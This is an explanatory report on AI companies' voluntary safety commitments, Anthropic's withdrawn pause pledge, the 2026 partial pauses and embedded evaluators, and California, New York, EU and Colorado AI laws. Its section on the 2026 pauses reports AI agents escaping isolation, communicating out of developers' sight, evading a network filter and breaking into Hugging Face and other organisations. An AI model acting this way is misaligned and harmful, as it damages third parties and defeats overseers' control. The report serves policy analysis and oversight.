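A company's public promises are easier to check than private advice, because outsiders can compare them with what the company did next. The most thorough check so far covers the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed: seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024.

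The companies earned 256 of 480 possible points, a mean of 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the mean was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies had made public by 31 December 2024, so a low score may mean that a company did little or only that it published little.

### How a promise became a score

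The White House document was three pages long and did not say what would count as keeping a promise. Wang and colleagues divided its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the document's own wording. The commitment on model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without its developer's safeguards, became three questions:

- Does the company keep the weights in a suitably secure environment?
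- Does it have a programme for detecting threats from insiders?
- Does it limit access to people whose jobs require it?

Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

Anthropic earned the first point for measures such as requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, and the second because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the policy described tools for managing access without specifically saying that Anthropic restricted access to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft also earned two points out of three, and Amazon and Google earned one each. If everyone else scored zero, the mean is:

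(3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) ÷ 16 = 16.7%

The paper's detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default because it does not develop frontier models, but the headline figure counts Palantir as zero. The tables give a mean of 23%, with ten companies scoring zero. The overall mean rounds to 53% either way.

| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
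| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on major social problems and AI education | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |

The 92% is inflated because companies whose models produce no audio or images got points by default. The eight companies whose models do produce them averaged 84%.

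Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US safety institute. The institute made this vague promise easier to keep because it gave companies somewhere to send the information.

### What the scores leave out

Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for them because it hadn't shown that they covered the risks named in the commitment. Security may justify withholding some information about weights, but at least one company met each of those three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

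The scoring could also be generous. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The audit also has no baseline from before the promises, which is a bigger problem for judging their influence. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children partly because of a 2019 source about a task force, published four years before the company signed the commitments. OpenAI could therefore have scored 83% whether the commitments changed a great deal at the company or almost nothing.

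The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, but this gap doesn't show that promising early made companies behave better. The July group included most of the largest developers, which have more safety staff and publish more. Inflection, a much smaller company, signed in July and scored 37%, below the September average. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced developers.

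Some companies may also have had few promises to keep. The September version covered only models more powerful than a company's best existing model, so a company that never built a better one could argue that most of the promises did not apply to it.

The audit's evidence ends 20 days before Trump took office. He left the commitments in place, and the companies had said they intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues. But nobody has repeated the scoring to check whether the companies still follow them.

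### The promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The others included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China and xAI. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

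Three days before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report that cited its Preparedness Framework. The Seoul promise could not have caused that framework, which dated from December 2023. Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published one days before the Seoul summit. The promise probably had more effect on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, since all three published frameworks in February 2025, around the deadline.

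xAI produced only a draft in time for Paris. It said that a revised version would follow within three months, missed that date and published its framework in August 2025.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 frameworks, ten from the original Seoul signatories and the other two from Nvidia and Magic, a smaller developer. The companies scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said what capability would make it pause development, although pausing was their most consequential promise in Seoul.

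The standard is demanding for a young industry, and a company's framework can score badly even when its engineers work carefully. But if a framework lacks clear limits, outsiders have little to hold the company to.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy had come closest to setting a clear limit, with a pledge to pause training more powerful models if the company's safety measures failed to keep up with their capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

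Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made the argument about competitors in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told Time that the change was understandable but suggested society was poorly prepared. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Painter's reply doesn't mention that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, which weakens the company's reasoning. A promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage.

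OpenAI had also made its safety requirements depend partly on what its rivals did, but earlier and more quietly. In April 2025 it added a clause to its framework that let it adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Why the companies paused in 2026

Transformer headlined its report on Anthropic's change *The end of voluntary pauses*, but both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work within about six months.

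In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

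| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, that did not meet tighter controls | Hugging Face breach; OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of some training; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Breaches of three organisations |
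| OpenAI, by 25 September | Most other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent got past a network filter on 20 September |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to the agent that evaded the filter, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

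A prior promise explains part of what OpenAI did. Its framework required safeguards during development, before any release, for a model that reached the "critical" level. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, it stopped the work that lacked the required controls, much as the framework required. A prior promise does not explain Anthropic's pause, because Anthropic had dropped its pledge six months earlier.

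Incidents explain the timing of the pauses much better, since each pause followed one within days or weeks. But not every incident led to a pause. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the trouble began two months before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. By its account, models in training had found a way to reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI later noticed agents from separate test environments communicating. The coalition's account may be biased, but if its dates are right, OpenAI paused training only after the behaviour had harmed an outside party and been publicly disclosed.

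A government tester may also have contributed. OpenAI said that Britain's AI Security Institute told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the scope of a routine hacking test. This was four days before the first pause in the table. The institute had run the test on simulated networks, so the models did not harm another victim.

There is less evidence that political pressure caused the August pauses. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI in September, too late to have caused them. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the industry had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach, but no published evidence connects the inquiry with a decision to pause.

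Companies had commercial reasons both for and against pausing, because a pause delays a product but a second breach could bring lawsuits and frighten customers. OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run resumed, so the August pauses did not delay the launch much. It made a larger commercial sacrifice later that month, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

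All of these pauses were partial and far smaller than the six-month halt that the 2023 pause letter had called for, and the companies decided when the August ones would end. They show that a developer can stop some training without waiting for its competitors, a step that Anthropic's February argument had made sound almost pointless.

### The pledge to let evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and, as a first step, committed his company to having independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

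The idea was older than the summer's incidents. Researchers, including METR in January 2025, had already argued that testing a finished model shortly before release was not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

- A model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
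- Models may recognise that they are being tested.

Apollo, a non-profit turned evaluation company, says that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain work from embedded evaluation, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. The episode fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, because specialists had a solution ready before the incidents made companies want one.

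On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes one page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The signatories accepted that these steps might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

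The accord has the same basic flaw that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both keep the promise while undergoing very different levels of scrutiny. It improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by requiring a review by someone outside the company.

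### What evaluators may see and publish

The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position had reportedly softened. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. With new ones, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

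Companies have technical secrets to protect, and an evaluator could take that knowledge to a rival. But the details most useful to a competitor may also be the ones readers need to judge a model's risks.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture did not meet.

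METR is a stronger choice of evaluator. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This is Anthropic's own description of the access, and METR's reports will better show whether it is accurate.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, shortly after California sued it over what the state called 80 incidents of "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted it had acted because of political pressure. But in the sentence the article quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord.

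| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and how well monitoring works |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended |

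Apollo's contract is evidence that an outside group shaped the content of a promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, proposed that evaluators test specific safety claims made by developers. Seven weeks later, OpenAI agreed that Apollo would test four such claims, including the claim that training had not encouraged models to subvert their developers.

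*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, on terms narrower than an employee's access. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable.

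Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes two critics. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". Korbak has a grievance, but he was also OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

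Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept the promise it made under the accord but not the one Altman made in September. The published terms support him, because an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues and could not read internal messages would not have an employee's normal access.

On 3 December, White House officials met all six signatories and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The 2023 commitments had no such deadlines, but the White House did not announce any penalty for missing the new ones.

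## AI safety laws: how they passed and how they have lasted

Unlike the White House accord, a law can impose penalties. Several US states and the European Union have passed AI laws since 2024, but lawmakers weakened or delayed most of them, often before any of their requirements took effect.

### California's vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* cites a New York Times report that he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers and activists discussed the technology's future. The post credits much of the bill's detail, however, to three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security Project Action. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. The advocates'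 part in SB 1047 is therefore public, unlike RAND's part in Biden's executive order.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to stop their largest models from causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. It would have banned them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Before training a model, they would also have needed a way to shut it down.

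Google, OpenAI and Meta campaigned against the bill. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. On 15 August, Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury. Bustamante describes this as a response to industry advice. Wiener said that many of the changes addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, though Anthropic did not get everything it had asked for (ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*). After these concessions, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", Pluribus News reported.

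The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, leaving the decision to Newsom. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking him to approve it, as did a group of Hollywood actors and directors. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed it. So did 165 companies and organisations, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

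Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

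### How SB 53 grew and shrank

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047. In its final report in June 2025, the group nevertheless adopted the motto "trust but verify" and recommended published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and third-party assessments.

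Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025 in roughly that form, so the vote is weak evidence of support for regulating developers. In July Wiener added safety plans and incident reports. An Assembly committee then added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) presents the audits as following the experts' advice.

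The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the provisions that lawmakers had cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns", along with the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers and whistleblower protection for contractors. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The committee had added the audit requirement itself, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition's success.

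It is harder to establish who asked for each cut. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener spoke to TechNet, an industry trade group. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". Insider negotiation plainly shaped the final text, but advocates and companies both took part in it.

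Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill.

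| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Before training | Shutdown capability, security measures and a written safety protocol | Nothing |
| Before release | Assess the model; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report that summarises risk assessments |
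| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Developer sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Redacted passages | Attorney general can read them | Developer keeps them and explains the redactions |
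| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; the Department of Technology recommends updates |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | No duties |
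| CalCompute | Included | Included |

The most important difference, shown in the third and fourth rows, is that SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough, while SB 53 lets it decide whether the developer published a plan and followed it. Under SB 53, a company can lower its standards as long as it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but it does not require developers to make such a pledge or keep one indefinitely.

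SB 53 still does more than a voluntary commitment, because a large developer can now face a fine if it breaks its own current plan or misleads the public about following it. It must also send summaries to the state describing the risks from models it uses internally, a danger that the Hugging Face breach later made obvious. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the law's sponsors, defended its transparency rules to San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy", meaning that they give lawmakers information for writing better-targeted rules later.

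The newspaper calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that killed 50 people would come to $20,000 a life. This is misleading, because the fine punishes a failure to publish, report or follow a plan, and victims can still sue under other laws. SB 1047's fines would have been much larger, but they would have applied only in cases of actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the least expensive the bill generally covered, they would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

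Changes to the definition of a reportable incident may matter more than the fines. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered any theft of model weights and any loss of control that damaged property. The final law covers these incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute objected that a theft is itself a warning, since whoever has the weights can remove the model's safeguards before hurting anyone.

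The 2026 breaches show that the wording can matter. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into another company, the incident would probably not meet SB 53's definition of loss of control unless someone was injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

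One late change did make the law stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

### Whether the failed bill helped the weaker one

Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047, that it did not cover small, specialised models, applies equally to SB 53. Both bills use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and SB 53 also exempts developers with lower revenue from most of its duties. His stated reasons for the veto therefore do not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. The bill's lighter duties, Anthropic's support and the backing of his own experts explain it better.

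The failed bill produced at least one of those conditions, the expert group. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener and *SB 53* (2025), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, both trace the group to the veto. SB 1047 also forced Newsom to say publicly that safety protocols were necessary, which would have made it awkward for him to reject a modest bill requiring them. Two of the three original sponsors returned, and the new bill reused much of the old one's structure.

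There is less evidence that SB 1047 made SB 53 look moderate. Tran (2025) notes in *Governing Frontier AI* that several critics of SB 1047 praised SB 53, including Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. But they might have praised a light transparency law just as readily if nobody had proposed a stricter one.

By 2025, most leading developers had also adopted safety frameworks, so SB 53 mainly made existing practice compulsory. The law's findings include this argument, along with the criticism that some companies' reports were not consistent or complete enough. The voluntary frameworks, an insider achievement, therefore made the law easier for companies to accept.

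Judging by the dates and documents, California would probably have passed a frontier AI law later, if at all, without SB 1047. The bill's sponsors made a broader claim on the day of the veto, that it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024)), but they had good reason to look for something positive in a defeat. Nobody can tell whether a bill as mild as SB 53 could have passed in 2024, a year before SB 53 did.

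Public support seems to have had less effect on the details. Unions, the state Democratic Party and safety groups all supported SB 53, and a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity found that 70% of Californians wanted strong AI laws. Lawmakers still removed the audits from the bill. General support for "strong" laws gives legislators little reason to protect a particular clause, especially when they negotiate its removal in private.

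OpenAI did not get what it wanted in California. It suggested that developers following the EU's Code of Practice should count as complying with the state's rules, according to *It's Round 2 in California*. The final law lets state officials accept a federal substitute, but only for the duty to report incidents. Tran describes this as a way to satisfy the state's requirements in general, which is broader than what the law's text allows.

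### New York's late amendments and the return of audits

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It let officials read most redacted passages, required developers to report incidents that increased the risk of serious harm even if no one had yet been hurt, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

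A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill, and can sign on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes. Lobbyists therefore had another six months to press Governor Kathy Hochul after the legislature voted in public on New York's AI safety bill. It was too early to judge the outcome in September 2025, when San Francisco Public Press suggested that the bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's.

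Hochul signed the act in December, with a deal that cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The deal kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. San Francisco Public Press reported that it also moved the start date to January 2027, and that the authors' press release on the signing did not mention the deal. Anyone who judged the act by the June vote or the December announcement would have overestimated what its authors had won.

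California dropped an audit provision from SB 53, but Illinois's SB 315 now provides for annual audits, and California's 2026 legislation also covers AI auditing. This fits Kingdon's account, in which policy ideas remain available until conditions favor them. The audits' value will depend on how much independence and access the auditors have, both of which were problems for outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic.

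### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It largely did not cover general-purpose models, which had no single intended use. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute and others argued that the law should cover these models, because otherwise the burden would fall on the smaller firms that built products with them.

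France proposed rules for general-purpose systems in the first half of 2022, while it chaired the Council, where the member states negotiate. The member states included such rules in their joint position that December. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November, so it cannot explain why they first included them. The timing is consistent with Transformer's claim that advocates inside regulatory bodies championed the Act's requirements for red-teaming and transparency, but it does not show that their work was decisive. European firms that built on other companies' models also had reasons to want the original developers covered.

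ChatGPT did affect the later negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed detailed duties for foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had earlier helped bring general-purpose AI into the law, but by then it had a prominent developer, Mistral, which lobbied against strict rules for foundation models.

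In December 2023, negotiators agreed on two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its models, with some exceptions for openly available ones. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

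The Act left the practical details to a Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained that the largest developers had separate workshops with the drafters. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

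The duties on new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were due a year later, but more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that firms needed were late. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay those rules. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the delay to a wider reaction against AI regulation.

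The amending law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The core duties on general-purpose models stayed in place.

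The delay mostly spared the part of the Act that safety advocates cared about most. One likely reason is that this part had fewer opponents. The rules for the most powerful models bind a handful of developers, most of which had already signed the Code, whereas the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe. A narrow law attracts less opposition, but it also does nothing about most of the harms that AI causes.

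### Colorado repeals an act that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was closer to the EU's high-risk rules than to SB 53. It covered AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care, and required companies to take care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

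Two years of bargaining followed his signature. Technology firms warned that the costs would drive companies out of the state, while other groups defended consumer protections (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). In 2025, lawmakers failed to agree on amendments but postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. After xAI and the US Justice Department went to court over the law, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original version that summer while the state prepared its replacement (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

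The replacement had support from both parties. Polis signed it weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect, so that act never did (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), and companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin. The law keeps rules on documentation, transparency and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). These rules start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays them.

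A statute may have little protection even without a change of government. In Colorado, the same governor signed both the act and its replacement. Opponents only had to delay the start date until lawmakers were ready to compromise. A law is especially vulnerable before it takes effect, because companies can describe its future costs in detail while nobody has yet benefited from it.

The federal government added to the pressure, but the evidence does not show how much. Polis had doubts before Trump returned to office, and industry had sought changes from the start. Not every state retreated. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

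### From enactment to enforcement

A few famous cases are not enough to estimate how often advocacy succeeds. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. That count covers AI bills of every kind, and nobody has published a matching one for bills backed by safety groups. Colorado's case is enough to show that statutes are not always secure after they pass. The contrast between narrow frontier laws and broader consumer laws is only suggestive, because it rests on a few examples that also differ in place, timing and political support.

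A law can also survive intact but change very little. California's Department of Justice told legislators that it could not carry out SB 53 without extra money, and estimated its costs at about $2 million a year for eight staff. Part of that was for reviewing incident reports, which the final law assigned to the Office of Emergency Services. But only the attorney general, who runs the department, can sue for the law's civil penalties, and SB 53 itself provided no funds.

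Outsiders can check whether developers have published their plans, but they cannot see the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency office must publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, so the public cannot yet tell whether companies reported the incidents they should have in 2026.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the state will take a leading developer to court. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation of SB 53, the maximum fine would be $80 million. Federal law could still override such state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would restrict new state requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports, although Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's authors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

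| Law | Enacted | Weakened or delayed | In force | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Never; vetoed September 2024 | August 2024, before the final votes | Never | None |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | August and September 2025, before the final votes | January 2026 | Possible; only the attorney general can seek civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | After passage, in a deal with the governor | January 2027 | Not yet possible |
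| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | During negotiations in late 2023 | August 2025 for new models | Possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2024 | July 2026, by the Omnibus | December 2027 and August 2028 | Not yet possible |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Postponed in 2025, replaced in May 2026 | Never | None |
| Colorado's replacement | May 2026 | xAI's lawsuit may delay it | Due January 2027 | Not yet possible |

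## The campaign against federal override of state AI laws

In May 2025, while California was still working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. They put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so they would not need Democratic votes. The ban would have halted existing state laws on AI and automated decisions as well as new ones, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

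The ban failed within seven weeks despite powerful support. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also backed it.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | House Energy and Commerce Committee advances the ban, 29–24 |
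| 16 May | 40 state attorneys general write to Congress against it |
| 22 May | House passes the budget bill, with the ban, by one vote |
| 3 June | 260 state legislators write against the ban; Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene turns against it |
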